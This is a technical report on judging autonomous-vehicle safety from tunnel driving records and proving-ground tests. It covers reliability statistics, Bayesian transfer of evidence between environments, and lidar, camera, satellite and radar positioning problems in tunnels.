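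Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give other reasons to expect failures in clusters. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. In their model, the chance of failure on each run depends on whether the previous run failed. Assuming independence was sometimes harmless in their examples, but it could also make claims too optimistic. In some cases, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. This may be because an isolated failure followed by a success shows that outcomes can change from run to run, while an unbroken series of successes might be one lucky result repeated many times.

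### Safety drivers and software updates

A safety driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused. If the driver prevents nine out of ten, an upper limit of 6 crashes per million miles with the driver in the car becomes 60 for the software alone. If the driver prevents 99 out of 100, it becomes 600. To make this correction, an evaluator has to know how good the driver is at catching errors, which is hard to measure in a tunnel where little happens.

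Kalra and Paddock say developers can instead examine every intervention and work out whether the car would have crashed without it. If even one of the interventions that Hill reported in the Loop prevented a crash, the software would have crashed at least once on its own, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply to it even though the record contains no crashes.

Zhao and colleagues warn against measuring safety by the number of interventions. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, for example because the ride is uncomfortable or they distrust the software. At other times neither the driver nor the software detects a danger, and luck prevents a crash. Better software may also make drivers less attentive or more trusting, so interventions can fall partly because they miss more errors.

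Software updates cause a different problem because, strictly speaking, the upper limit applies to one version of the software. If a fleet drove its 500,000 miles with ten versions in turn, 50,000 miles each, the upper limit for the latest version would be 60 injury crashes per million miles. Frequent updates would reduce the correlation between trips but leave each version with fewer miles.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an improving trend doesn't guarantee that every update is an improvement. Developers may reply that each version is better than the last, and often they will be right, but the version about to go into use is the one that matters. If the latest update had made it worse, developers relying on a forecast from past versions would not find out until the car failed.

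Restarting the count after a failure is lenient because it discards a bad result, whereas restarting after a clean record is cautious because it discards only good ones. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, illustrate this with earlier work by Littlewood and Wright. Software must respond correctly 4,602 times in a row to show a 99% chance of getting the next 46 responses right. If it fails once, the cautious approach is to keep all the results and assume the repair changed nothing, which raises the total to 9,229 responses. A tester who repaired the fault and restarted the count would always finish sooner, since the failure must have come within the first 4,602 responses. A tunnel operator who resets the mileage after a crash and a software fix therefore makes the test easier.

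### Starting from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before its first test mile. They may have simulation results, or the car may have a separate emergency-braking system simple enough to verify thoroughly. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can express this knowledge as probabilities, called a prior, and update them with the test results. But the assessor has to give a probability to every possible crash rate. When crashes are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on those choices, and there may be little evidence for them.

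Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to keep the assessor from becoming overconfident by choosing a convenient prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a certain engineering goal. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

In the main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, but the claim to prove is only that the car is no worse than a human driver. The least favourable prior gives the car a 90% chance of just meeting the goal and a 10% chance of being very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that the car is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death raises the odds a little, because a car that meets the goal is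 more likely to drive it without one than a car slightly worse than human drivers. Reaching 19 to 1 takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

The reduction in required miles depends on the assessor's 90% confidence that the car meets the engineering goal. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however far the car drives. Conservative versions of the calculation can require much more testing. In Salako and Muhammad's example, one version raises the required number of consecutive correct responses from 4,602 to 46,861.

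The method is more practical for modest claims. Zhao and colleagues consider industrial or farm vehicles that work in restricted areas, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. If testers are already 90% confident that the vehicle meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, while RAND's method would need two to three times as many. A tunnel fleet could use this method for minor failures such as needless stops, though presumably not for injuries to passengers.

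### When the prior evidence comes from somewhere else

Salako and Muhammad's method does not rule out using tunnel miles as prior evidence for street safety, since they include successful operation in other environments among the kinds of evidence an assessor can use. The important question is what the assessor has to believe about the two environments to use tunnel miles this way.

Zhao and colleagues considered a company that has tested its car in City A and wants to deploy it in City B. An assessor must state their confidence that the death rate in B will be no higher than in A. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in A without a death, enough to prove the safety claim there. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles in B without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice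 what it needed in A.

A little doubt adds so many required miles because a perfect record in City A has two possible explanations. The car may be excellent everywhere, or it may be excellent in A and not good enough in B. More miles in A cannot show which is true, just as tunnel miles could not distinguish system A from system B. Beyond a certain point, more miles in A even increase the number needed in B, because a longer perfect record makes it more plausible that A suits this car unusually well.

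To apply this to a tunnel and a street, an assessor would have to believe that the car crashes no more often on the street than in the tunnel. Hardly anyone would be 80% confident of that. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets its goal in the tunnel must be more than 10% confident that the street is no worse. Otherwise, the guaranteed confidence in the car on the street is zero, no matter how many accident-free miles it has driven in either place, and the assessor would have to start with separate evidence about the street instead of the tunnel evidence.

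Evidence transfers better in the other direction, from harder conditions to easier ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting can stand in for about 120 in the new one. The assessor is 90% confident that the new setting is no worse, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of it, compared with 14% of the old one. Even with a move to easier conditions, each old scenario counts for only about an eighth of a new one. By the same logic, a good record on city streets could help to support a claim about a tunnel, at least if the tunnel's lighting caused no new faults.

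An assessor could make a weaker assumption, for example that the car crashes at most 50 times as often per mile on the street as in the tunnel. The hypothetical limit of 6 injury crashes per million tunnel miles would then become 300 per million street miles, nearly 400 times the American rate for reported injuries. The factor of 50 would also need evidence, most obviously records of the same car on streets, and an assessor with those records could estimate the street rate directly.

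Developers can build up such records gradually by putting a few cars into service and, if those drive safely, using the results to justify adding more. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues call this practice "confidence bootstrapping", argue that it is inevitable, and use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage. Boring could do this in the Loop by removing the drivers from a few cars first. Each stage would provide evidence for the next one in the tunnel, but the first driverless trip on a street would still need evidence from streets.

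## How sensors and positioning behave inside tunnels

Whether good driving in a tunnel predicts good driving on a street depends partly on the car's sensors. A tunnel removes much of what hinders them on a street, such as rain, snow, low sun and parked cars that hide pedestrians. But the car also loses the satellite signal, the brightness changes abruptly at each end, and the walls look alike for hundreds of metres. These problems are less common on streets. A car can therefore fail in a tunnel because of a positioning method that works on almost any street, or pass there with cameras that don't work well enough in rain at night.

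A self-driving car uses sensors to detect what is around it and to determine its position. In a single-lane tunnel, a car can keep its lane and its distance from the car in front without knowing how far along the tunnel it is. But if the car uses a stored map to time its braking for a bend or a station, an error of 20 m along the tunnel can make it brake 20 m too late.

### Cameras

A camera sets its exposure from the brightness of the images it has just taken, so its first images are too dark when a car drives from sunshine into a tunnel and too bright when it comes out. If the camera took, for illustration, half a second to adjust, the car would travel about 8 m in that time at 35 mph and about 13 m at 60 mph. Firm braking from 35 mph takes roughly 18 m, so noticing a stopped car 8 m late would add nearly half to the stopping distance. Cameras that combine short and long exposures should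 have less trouble.

The same jump in brightness occurs at underpasses and car parks, so a failure to handle it would matter on ordinary roads too. A tunnel loop tests for this failure only on trips that pass through daylight, such as those to the outdoor station at Encore in Las Vegas.

Some camera problems in published tunnel data come from how researchers set up the cameras. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous LiDAR Dataset for Benchmarking Robust Localization in Diverse Degenerate Scenarios*, recorded 64 km of camera and lidar data in seven kinds of places where positioning is hard. They fixed the exposure time to make the images more uniform, and many of the underground images came out too dark.

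Repeated wall texture can also cause errors in software that estimates a car's movement by tracking how marks on the wall shift from one image to the next. If a wall has identical joints every 2 m and the camera takes ten images a second, a car at 35 mph moves about 1.6 m between images. The new image then looks the same as if the car had rolled back 0.4 m. A faster camera, a rough estimate of the car's speed, or a stain or sign that appears only once resolves the ambiguity.

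Coloured lamps, which Hill mentioned in describing the Loop's lighting, can remove contrast even in bright light. Red and black paint both reflect almost nothing under a pure blue lamp, so they look alike to a camera. Glossy or wet walls can also reflect headlights and brake lights, and the reflections may resemble another vehicle. Such reflections may have caused the phantom trucks that heise online's reporter saw on a Tesla's display, though a software fault is just as possible.

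### Satellite positioning and drift

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals from at least four satellites, and rock and concrete block those signals. Zhang, Ress and colleagues (2026), in *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments*, carried a device with a satellite receiver, lidar, camera and motion sensors through a park in Stuttgart, including a 30 m underpass, and through a large construction hall. They compared its position estimates with checkpoints surveyed to within 1 cm. The receiver used corrections from fixed base stations, which make it accurate to centimetres under an open sky. Near buildings and trees, its error grew to several metres, and where it lost the signal completely, the error was 10 to 40 m.

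Streets between tall buildings can cause the same kind of error, so a car that copes with a tunnel has shown an ability it may also need in a city centre. However, the complete loss of satellite signal deep inside a tunnel is easy to detect, while a signal that has bounced off a building can produce a position that looks valid but is wrong. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2021) found in *GM-Livox* that their receiver's estimate of its own accuracy was sometimes unreliable.

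Without satellite signals, a car can estimate its position by adding up its movements from its last known position, but small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t², or 18 m after a minute. The error from counting wheel turns grows more slowly, with distance rather than with the square of time. If the software has the wheel's circumference wrong by 1%, the estimate will be off by 8.5 m after 850 m.

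Wang and colleagues drove through an 850 m road tunnel with six lidars, motion sensors, a wheel sensor and a satellite receiver. They measured position errors over 30 seconds at each end, half inside the tunnel and half outside. The satellite position was off by about 3.1 m horizontally at the entrance and 2.3 m at the exit, while the combined system was off by 0.4 m and 0.7 m. The smaller errors are only approximate, because the reference position came from a navigation unit that drifts by about 0.3 m during a minute without satellites. Still, the result suggests that a car with enough other sensors can manage without satellites for the length of an ordinary road tunnel.

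Evaluators should check how a developer calculated an accuracy figure. Researchers commonly shift and rotate the whole estimated path to fit the true one as closely as possible before they measure the error. If the software places the car 5 m too far along the tunnel for the entire trip, the error after fitting is close to zero. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs through the construction hall, the error was 9 cm with fitting and 37 cm without it.

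### Why a smooth tube is hard for lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points on the surrounding surfaces, typically ten times a second. Because it supplies its own light, darkness doesn't affect it. To estimate how far the car has moved, software matches each scan with the previous one:

1. Start with a guess at the movement, for example that the speed hasn't changed.
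2. Pair each point in the new scan with the nearest point in the old one.
3. Find the shift and rotation that make the squared distances between the pairs as small as possible.
4. Pair the points again after this correction, and repeat until the answer stops changing.

Laser pulses rarely hit the same spots twice, so many programs measure the distance from each new point to the wall surface recorded earlier, instead of to an earlier point. Only movement towards or away from a wall changes that distance. If the car moves parallel to a flat wall, every new point still lies on the wall's surface and the distances remain zero.

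The 3 × 3 matrix A = Σ n nᵀ shows how well a scan determines movement in each direction. The sum is over all points in the scan, and n is the wall's normal at each point, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface. Each eigenvalue λ of A measures how much information the scan contains about movement along the corresponding eigenvector. If each distance has a random error of σ and the rotation is known, the error in the estimated movement along that eigenvector is about σ/√λ.

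Take a straight tunnel with a square cross-section that runs along the x axis. The lidar records 200 points on the side walls, whose normals are (0, 1, 0) or (0, −1, 0), and 200 on the road and ceiling, whose normals are (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1). The sum is:

A = 200 × (the y direction) + 200 × (the z direction) + 0 × (the x direction)

The eigenvalues are 200 sideways, 200 vertically and 0 along the tunnel. With σ = 2 cm, the software can determine sideways movement to within 2/√200, or about 0.14 cm. It cannot determine movement along the tunnel, where the formula divides by zero, because every forward movement fits the scans equally well.

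In practice the eigenvalue is slightly above zero. If measurement noise tilts the estimated normals by about half a degree, each has an x component of roughly 0.01. The eigenvalue along the tunnel becomes 400 × 0.01², or 0.04, and the formula gives an error of 10 cm per scan. This figure is misleadingly small, because the tilt is noise and contains no information about the car's movement. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a solution produced by noise. That solution may show the car as stationary, even though at 35 mph it has travelled 1.6 m since the last scan.

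Even a small structure can greatly reduce the error. If four points fall on the end of a cabinet that faces along the tunnel, the eigenvalue rises to 4 and the error falls to 1 cm, provided the software pairs those points correctly. A bend of constant radius is of limited help because the walls still match if the car moves along the curve and turns with it. In a perfectly round tube, the walls also match if the car rolls about the tube's axis, but a flat road surface removes that ambiguity.

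Other vehicles cause more trouble than an empty tunnel. Suppose 40 points fall on the back of a van in front. That surface faces along the tunnel, so the eigenvalue becomes 40 and the calculated error is only 0.3 cm. But if the van is moving at the same speed as the car, the distance between them doesn't change, and the best match has the car standing still. The calculated error would still be small, because the formula assumes that the surfaces don't move.

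### Lidar tests in real tunnels

Chen and colleagues tested seven positioning programs in metro tunnels, using a handheld device and a small wheeled robot. Some tunnels had the smooth lining that a boring machine leaves, and others had irregular walls. With a 64-beam lidar, nearly all the errors in the irregular tunnels were below 0.4 m. In ten recordings from the smooth tunnels, six of the programs either failed or had errors of more than 100 m every time. The seventh completed half the recordings, with errors between 1.4 and 80 m. We would expect this difference from the eigenvalues, because irregular walls have surfaces that face partly along the tunnel.

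The same dataset includes three drives through city road tunnels with a 16-beam lidar. Every program failed on every drive, except for one result with an error of 40 m. The lidars and programs are a few years old, so these results are better evidence of why lidar positioning fails than of how often current cars would fail.

In *Odyssey* (2026), Kurda, Steuernagel and colleagues drove a car with a 128-beam lidar over 12 routes, three times each, for a total of 163 km. They used a very accurate laser gyroscope to track the car's true position without satellites. This reference drifted by about 0.3 m over 450 m in indoor car parks. They ran four freely available programs on the recordings, with mostly default settings. KISS-ICP and MAD-ICP use lidar alone, RKO-LIO adds motion sensors, and the researchers' own OSM-ICP adds a map. The table gives the error in metres over stretches of 100 m.

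| Recording | KISS-ICP | MAD-ICP | RKO-LIO | OSM-ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City tunnel, first run | 18.8 | 21.9 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| City tunnel, second run | 10.9 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| City tunnel, third run | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Motorway with long tunnel, third run | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Inner-city streets, three runs | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Indoor car parks, six runs | 0.9–1.1 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.6 |

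All four programs failed in the first city run, while the car was accelerating in stop-and-go traffic. Kurda and colleagues found that the programs had matched moving cars instead of the fixed walls. The programs recovered once the car left the tunnel and there were more fixed surfaces to match. Some programs also failed in tunnels with little or no traffic, so traffic doesn't fully explain the failures.

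The same car and software gave very different results on different runs through the same tunnel. KISS-ICP's error was 18.8 m on the first run and 1.6 m on the third, so an evaluator who had only the third run would have greatly underestimated how large the error can be. Repeated runs through a tunnel are therefore more informative if the traffic varies.

The car parks also had no satellite signal, yet positioning was no harder there than on streets, presumably because car parks have pillars, corners and ramps. In a tunnel loop, a lidar car might be able to work out its position most easily at the stations, even though they have the most difficult traffic.

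These programs are research software, and a commercial car would combine lidar with other sensors, which can make a big difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiment in an 850 m tunnel, the position estimates of two programs that used a single lidar stopped at the entrance, and a third program's estimate moved backwards halfway through. Their own system, with more lidars and a wheel sensor, tracked its position correctly. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the single lidar also had a narrow field of view. But a wheel sensor directly measures movement along the road, which lidar can't determine in a smooth tunnel.

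### Preparing for a tunnel without satellites

*Zeus* (Burnett, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes how a University of Toronto team prepared for a student competition at Mcity, a mock town in Michigan for testing self-driving cars. The June 2019 course included a tunnel that might block satellite signals. The team had also seen the car's satellite-based position jump by more than 50 cm several times during a year of testing.

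The team planned to match lidar scans with a detailed map of Mcity made in advance. Matching scans with a map prevents errors from building up over a long drive, but it wouldn't reduce uncertainty about the car's position along a featureless tunnel. In an earlier test, most position errors were below 10 cm and none exceeded 14 cm. However, the team measured those errors against a satellite-based reference, so the test presumably took place where satellite reception was good.

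During the team's only hour of practice at Mcity, the lidar positioning then went wrong in a way that months of testing elsewhere had missed. The students switched to satellite and motion sensors and used the lidar only to correct the offset between the satellite position and their map. They had originally chosen lidar positioning because that kind of system is weak in tunnels. Zeus still came first in the challenge that included the tunnel, but judges scored the whole course, so the win doesn't show how accurate the car's position was in the tunnel.

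Another approach is to add a sensor that uses different information. *Thermal-LiDAR Fusion for Robust Tunnel Localization in GNSS-Denied and Low-Visibility Conditions* (Schichler, Festlo and colleagues, 2025) combines lidar with a thermal camera, which can work in darkness and smoke. The researchers tested this combination on a simulated vehicle in a digital copy of an Austrian test tunnel. They report a large drift in the results, although they call the positioning accurate in the abstract. After about ten minutes, the estimated direction of travel was significantly wrong. The speed estimate from the thermal camera was also wrong because a single camera can't measure depth.

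Even a lidar program designed for long corridors had difficulty in this tunnel. The system lacked the two simplest remedies, a wheel sensor and a separate motion sensor. The copy may also have been smoother than the real tunnel, which would have made the test unrealistically hard.

### Radar, reflections and the Swiss study

Radar measures distance and closing speed with radio waves, which darkness and changes in brightness do not affect. Its main difficulty in a tunnel is echoes, because a smooth wall can act as a mirror. A wave may travel to the car in front and return off the wall. If that car is 30 m ahead and the wall is 2 m to the right, the reflected wave can make a second car appear about 4 m to the right, inside the concrete. Software can discard this false car if it has the wall's position, but this is harder on a bend, where the wall lies straight ahead.

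Radar can't always distinguish a stopped car from a piece of tunnel wall by closing speed, because when either is directly ahead, it approaches at the self-driving car's own speed. If the software ignores echoes from stationary objects, it may miss the stopped car, and if it reacts to all of them, the self-driving car may brake for a wall it is about to steer past. Street furniture and metal bridges cause similar echoes on ordinary roads, but a tunnel has reflecting surfaces on all sides for its whole length.

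van Linn, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Automatisiertes Fahren im Strassentunnel*, list reflections among the questions that still need tests under real conditions. They wanted to know which kinds of tunnel wall disturb sensors least and when reflections impair them. The Swiss federal roads office commissioned the study from an engineering firm and the university ETH Zurich because it wants highly automated cars to be able to use national roads by 2030.

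The study examined the hypothesis that tunnels on major roads are "predestined" for promoting automated driving. The researchers reviewed the literature and found that it was still unclear how automated vehicles behave in tunnels, and that cameras, lidar and radar all lost considerable performance under real conditions. They then collected criteria from experts through workshops and a questionnaire, and identified 23 tunnels as possible test routes. After discussions with the roads office's regional branches, they recommended seven.

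The researchers concluded that the hypothesis was correct, but this was a judgement about where to test and which roads to develop, not evidence that automated cars already drive safely in tunnels. According to the study, tunnels will probably need suitable lighting, clear lane markings, accident detection and equipment for communicating with vehicles. This equipment could inform a car about an emergency ahead that its own sensors can't detect. It would also make success in the tunnel weaker evidence about how the car would perform on streets without such equipment.

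### Cars that rely on cameras

The problems with exposure, coloured light and repeated texture described above also affect cars that use cameras without lidar or radar, such as the Teslas in Las Vegas. These cars also lose satellite signals, and their position estimates then drift, although wheel and motion sensors can limit the drift. The radar echoes and lidar error figures don't apply to them. A wall that is perfectly smooth to a lidar may have stains, joints and lamps that a camera can track, so the lidar failures are not evidence that a camera-based car would lose its position in the same tunnel.

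Kurda and colleagues' finding about traffic may still be relevant, because software that estimates movement from images can also make mistakes when a moving truck fills much of the view. The thermal camera's difficulty estimating speed is less relevant, because a car can get its speed from its wheels and overlapping cameras can measure depth.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of lidar more directly by running the same program with and without it, using the camera, motion sensors and satellite receiver both times. In the first park run, the average error was 0.19 m without lidar and 0.07 m with it. In the second, through the same area, it was 0.91 m without lidar and 0.09 m with it. The researchers attribute the 0.91 m error to the camera software losing track in the underpass, where the walls had little texture.

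Those figures come from processing the whole recording afterwards, when the program could correct the car's path inside the underpass using satellite positions from after it. A moving car doesn't have those later positions. When the program estimated the car's position live, the errors in the second run were 2.7 m without lidar and 3.2 m with it, possibly because the program fixed the car's orientation too early. A different program with lidar had a live error of 0.15 m, so the choice of software can matter more than whether the car has lidar.

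Zhang and colleagues walked through the 30 m underpass, which a car at 35 mph would cross in about two seconds. Their test shows that a camera can lose track in a short, dark tunnel, but an evaluator would need measurements from a moving Tesla to know how often that happens in the Loop.

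## Staged tests on proving grounds

Safe driving depends partly on how a car responds to what its sensors detect, and staged tests measure that response. On a proving ground, engineers can send a child-sized dummy in front of a car a dozen times in a morning and find the distance at which the car no longer stops in time. How well the results apply to city streets depends on how realistic the dummies, the other drivers and the roads are.

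### One test from start to finish

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran staged tests on a Tesla Model 3 at Mcity, the mock town where the Zeus team competed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* sets out the method, and *Part II* reports the results (both Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The car used version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, the product that Boring tried in the Las Vegas tunnels, though not necessarily the same version.

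The researchers started with a library of driving skills and kept 14 that a car needs on city streets, such as responding to a car that cuts in just ahead. The matching types of crash made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. That figure overstates the test's coverage, because each type of crash can happen in far more ways than anyone can stage. On the track, they tested two of the 14 skills: responding to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk, and responding to an oncoming car that turns left across the Tesla's path.

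Testers then choose the starting distance, which can make the same situation easy, hard or impossible. With nothing in its way, the Tesla drove at 20 mph on the test road. At that speed, a car can stop for a pedestrian 15 m away by braking at 2.7 m/s² if it starts at once. If it waits a second, only 6 m remain and it must brake at 6.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

Liu and colleagues graded each case by comparing the braking it required with how hard human drivers brake. For cut-ins, they used 11,701 examples from recorded traffic. A medium-risk case requires braking that drivers reached in 1% to 10% of those examples, and a high-risk case requires braking that they reached in fewer than 1%. They left out cases that needed almost no response or harder braking than any human had managed. These exclusions reduce the false acceptances and false rejections that Li and colleagues warn about.

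Timing matters just as much. If a dummy child moves at 1.5 m/s and starts 3 m from the car's path, it needs two seconds to get there. The car covers 18 m in that time, so the dummy should set off when the car is 18 m away. If it starts 0.2 seconds late, the car will be almost 2 m closer when the child reaches its path, which changes the test. At Mcity, the dummies rode on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The researchers put precise satellite receivers on the platforms and on the Tesla, and the platforms adjusted their movements to the Tesla's position and speed. The Tesla received no data from the test equipment and relied on its own sensors.

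The same receivers recorded the ground truth, meaning the actual position of each vehicle and dummy at each moment. Testers need this to measure how much room the car left. The method suits an outdoor track but wouldn't work in a tunnel, where satellite signals don't reach.

Finally, in the full procedure, the testers run each case three times, and a single collision counts as a failure. On the track, the Tesla faced five cases of each of the two situations, with at least one at each risk level, and avoided a collision in all ten.

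Ten passes are encouraging, but the sample is small. A car with a 26% chance of a collision in each case would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten. Both situations took place at 20 mph, and Liu and colleagues say they meant to demonstrate the procedure, not to test the Tesla comprehensively. Still, unlike the Loop's public record, the ten cases document how Tesla's software responded to a person-shaped object in the road, under conditions that other testers could reproduce.

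### What repeated runs establish

Because testers can recreate a situation almost exactly, they can find where a system starts to fail. If a car stops for the dummy from 26 m but hits it from 10 m, the testers try 18 m, then 14 m or 22 m depending on the result. By halving the range each time, they find the limit to within 1 m after four distances, which takes 12 runs at three runs per distance.

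The recorded speeds also help to explain a failure. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Michigan work, describes two collisions in a simulated copy of Mcity. The car was running Autoware, a freely available Level 4 driving program. In the first collision, a pedestrian began crossing 14.7 m ahead, which the researchers classed as low risk. Autoware didn't brake until the car was very close, and never braked harder than 2.5 m/s². In the second, another car turned left across its path. Autoware began braking within a second but reached only 3 m/s² when it needed more than 4.3 m/s². A developer would look for a delay in recognising the pedestrian in the first case and a limit on braking force in the second.

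Repeating tests also exposes systems that work only some of the time, which a single demonstration could easily miss. NHTSA's *Research & Evaluation* summarises tests of four 2022 cars that brake automatically when reversing. The testers varied the speed, the size of the pedestrian dummy and how far it overlapped the car's path. None of the cars consistently avoided the dummies.

Counting collisions is a crude way to score a test, however, because a car can avoid a collision and still drive badly. In the 2026 simulations, Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk in 150 runs, but in six of them it drove into the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it. In most of the others, it waited for several seconds. Liu and colleagues score both behaviors, since a near miss frightens people and needless waiting or braking can cause a rear-end crash.

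Nobody can test every distance and speed, so the Michigan method assumes that a car that passes at one setting will very probably pass at similar settings. It assumes this holds over a smaller range in riskier cases, so the researchers spaced those tests more closely. If a car passes them all, they certify the skill at a stated level of confidence, which was 95% in their tests. That figure depends on the assumption about similar settings, which could be wrong given the inconsistencies that Li and colleagues found in most of the driving programs they tested.

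### From the track to rural Ohio

One project tested a Level 3 prototype on a closed track and used the results to set limits on where the car could drive itself. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness for Public Road Deployment* (Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues, 2025) describes staged tests grouped by function, covering positioning, route planning, detecting objects and avoiding collisions, following another car, and dealing with traffic at several kinds of junction. The team ran the tests at the Transportation Research Center, a large proving ground in Ohio, and chose speeds and other settings to match the public roads where the car would go.

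The main aim of the tests was to find the limits of the prototype's safe operational design domain. The operator then used those limits on public roads as rules for when to switch the system on and off. Using track results this way is more modest and easier to defend than using them to certify a car as safe. If the system fails at a certain kind of junction on the track, that is a good reason to have a human drive at such junctions, but a pass means only that the tests gave no reason to forbid the system there.

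The meaning of a pass also depends on how the car does the task. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) lists the abilities of the project's cars. They detected traffic lights but relied on a detailed map to locate stop signs. A successful stop at a sign on the track would therefore test the map and the positioning, not the car's ability to see the sign, and would not show whether the car would stop for a temporary sign at roadworks. The cars also avoided obstacles only by changing speed, so a test that required swerving would have been pointless.

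The same project tested a pair of trucks in which the second automatically kept its distance from the first. The drivers, who had trained on a test track, noticed a difference on public roads, where the sensors picked up guardrails and bridge abutments. In about 5,000 miles of automated following, the system reacted six times as if a collision were imminent. Two of these reactions were proper responses to hard braking ahead, but in the other four the system wrongly classified a passing vehicle as too close. The track sessions show how a track can lack ordinary objects that nobody considered part of the test, but they were for training drivers, so they don't prove that a formal track test would have missed the problem.

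### Dummies, scripts and advance notice

A test dummy has to be soft enough for a car to hit safely, but sensors must still detect it as the real object it represents. NHTSA first focused on rear-end crashes, and its early equipment included balloon cars that worked only in tests where one car approaches another in line. As driving software was developed to handle merging and turning, testers needed targets that were realistic in more kinds of encounters.

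Test targets need to be realistic in different ways for different sensors. Radar responds to how strongly a surface reflects radio waves, so a foam car needs reflective material to resemble a metal one, and repeated impacts may alter the reflection. NHTSA has measured how repeatable these reflections are. *Passenger vehicle surrogate test target radar return repeatability* (Zeits, Nagy and colleagues, 2025) covers the dummy car, and *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation* (Rossman, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers pedestrian mannequins. But a mannequin could produce an identical echo every time without that echo resembling a person's. If the echo is too strong, the test is too easy, and if it is too weak, a good car may fail. The echo would not affect a Tesla that relies on cameras, but the car might react differently to a child mannequin that glides along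 without moving its legs than to a real child walking.

The dummy also follows a script. In the cut-in tests, Liu and colleagues had the other car hold its speed and ignore the car under test once it started to change lanes. This makes the test easy to repeat, but harsher than real traffic, where a human driver might notice the danger and brake. The script is milder in other respects. A pedestrian at a kerb may step forward, hesitate because the car hasn't slowed, and step forward again just as the car's software determines that the way is clear. A dummy on a fixed path can't react to the car this way, so passing the test doesn't show that a car can handle a pedestrian who does.

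Developers who know the test in advance might tune the software to brake early for the foam car on the test road, without improving it anywhere else. Zhao and Peng (2017), in *From the Lab to the Street*, criticise fixed lists of tests on similar grounds. They also object to using the worst case anyone can think of instead, because what is hardest for one car may not be hardest for another, and because an extreme test doesn't show how often the danger arises. Choosing distances and speeds at random from a published range would make it harder to prepare for the exact test, while still letting developers know what they have to handle.

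Outsiders also can't inspect developers' own staged tests. Waymo has published how it argues that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and Cruise and Aurora, two other self-driving companies, have described their safety processes. But according to Liu and colleagues, the details of these companies' test protocols are largely unavailable. The published accounts are useful descriptions of how the companies organise the work, but they are not evidence that the cars are safe.

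### How well a track's roads fit real traffic

Testers can replace a dummy or rewrite a script more easily than they can move a junction. In *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?*, Chen, Arief and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how well a proving ground's roads accommodate traffic from real streets. They compared Mcity with Uber's Almono test site in Pittsburgh and K-City in South Korea.

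The researchers began with 976 recordings from Ann Arbor, Michigan, of two vehicles driving near each other. A statistical model divided the recordings wherever the pattern of movement changed, for example when a car stopped following another and began to pass it. The researchers discarded pieces in which neither vehicle moved more than 5 m, which left 2,476 short encounters. They sorted these into five groups, including strong interaction at a junction and two vehicles in the same lane.

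A computer then tried to fit each encounter onto a map of the proving ground. It slid and turned the two paths together, keeping their positions relative to each other, to find where both lay closest to roads. Each path's score falls linearly from 1, if its average distance from the nearest road is zero, to 0, if that distance is 2 m or more. The encounter's score is the average of the two paths' scores.

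Suppose a turning car's path has ten points. Eight lie exactly on a road, and two are 2 m from the nearest road. The average distance is 0.2 units, so the path scores 0.8. If the other car's path fits perfectly, it scores 1, and the encounter scores 0.9. A path that is 2 m from the nearest road at every point scores zero.

| Proving ground | Area (acres) | Average fit, relative to Mcity | Fit per acre, relative to Mcity |
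|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity | 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Almono | 42 | 0.986 | 0.75 |
| K-City | 88 | 0.994 | 0.36 |

Mcity, K-City and Almono are almost equal overall. Mcity did better on junction encounters where the vehicles interacted strongly, probably because it has roundabouts, ramps and junctions at several angles, while most blocks at Almono are square. K-City and Almono did slightly better when both vehicles were in the same lane, since their roads are longer. Mcity's lead over K-City is only 0.6%, and it may mean nothing, because the fitting method relies on random guesses and Chen and colleagues stopped adding guesses once doing so changed the score by less than 1%. All the traffic data also came from Ann Arbor, where Mcity is, which could favour a track modelled on similar streets.

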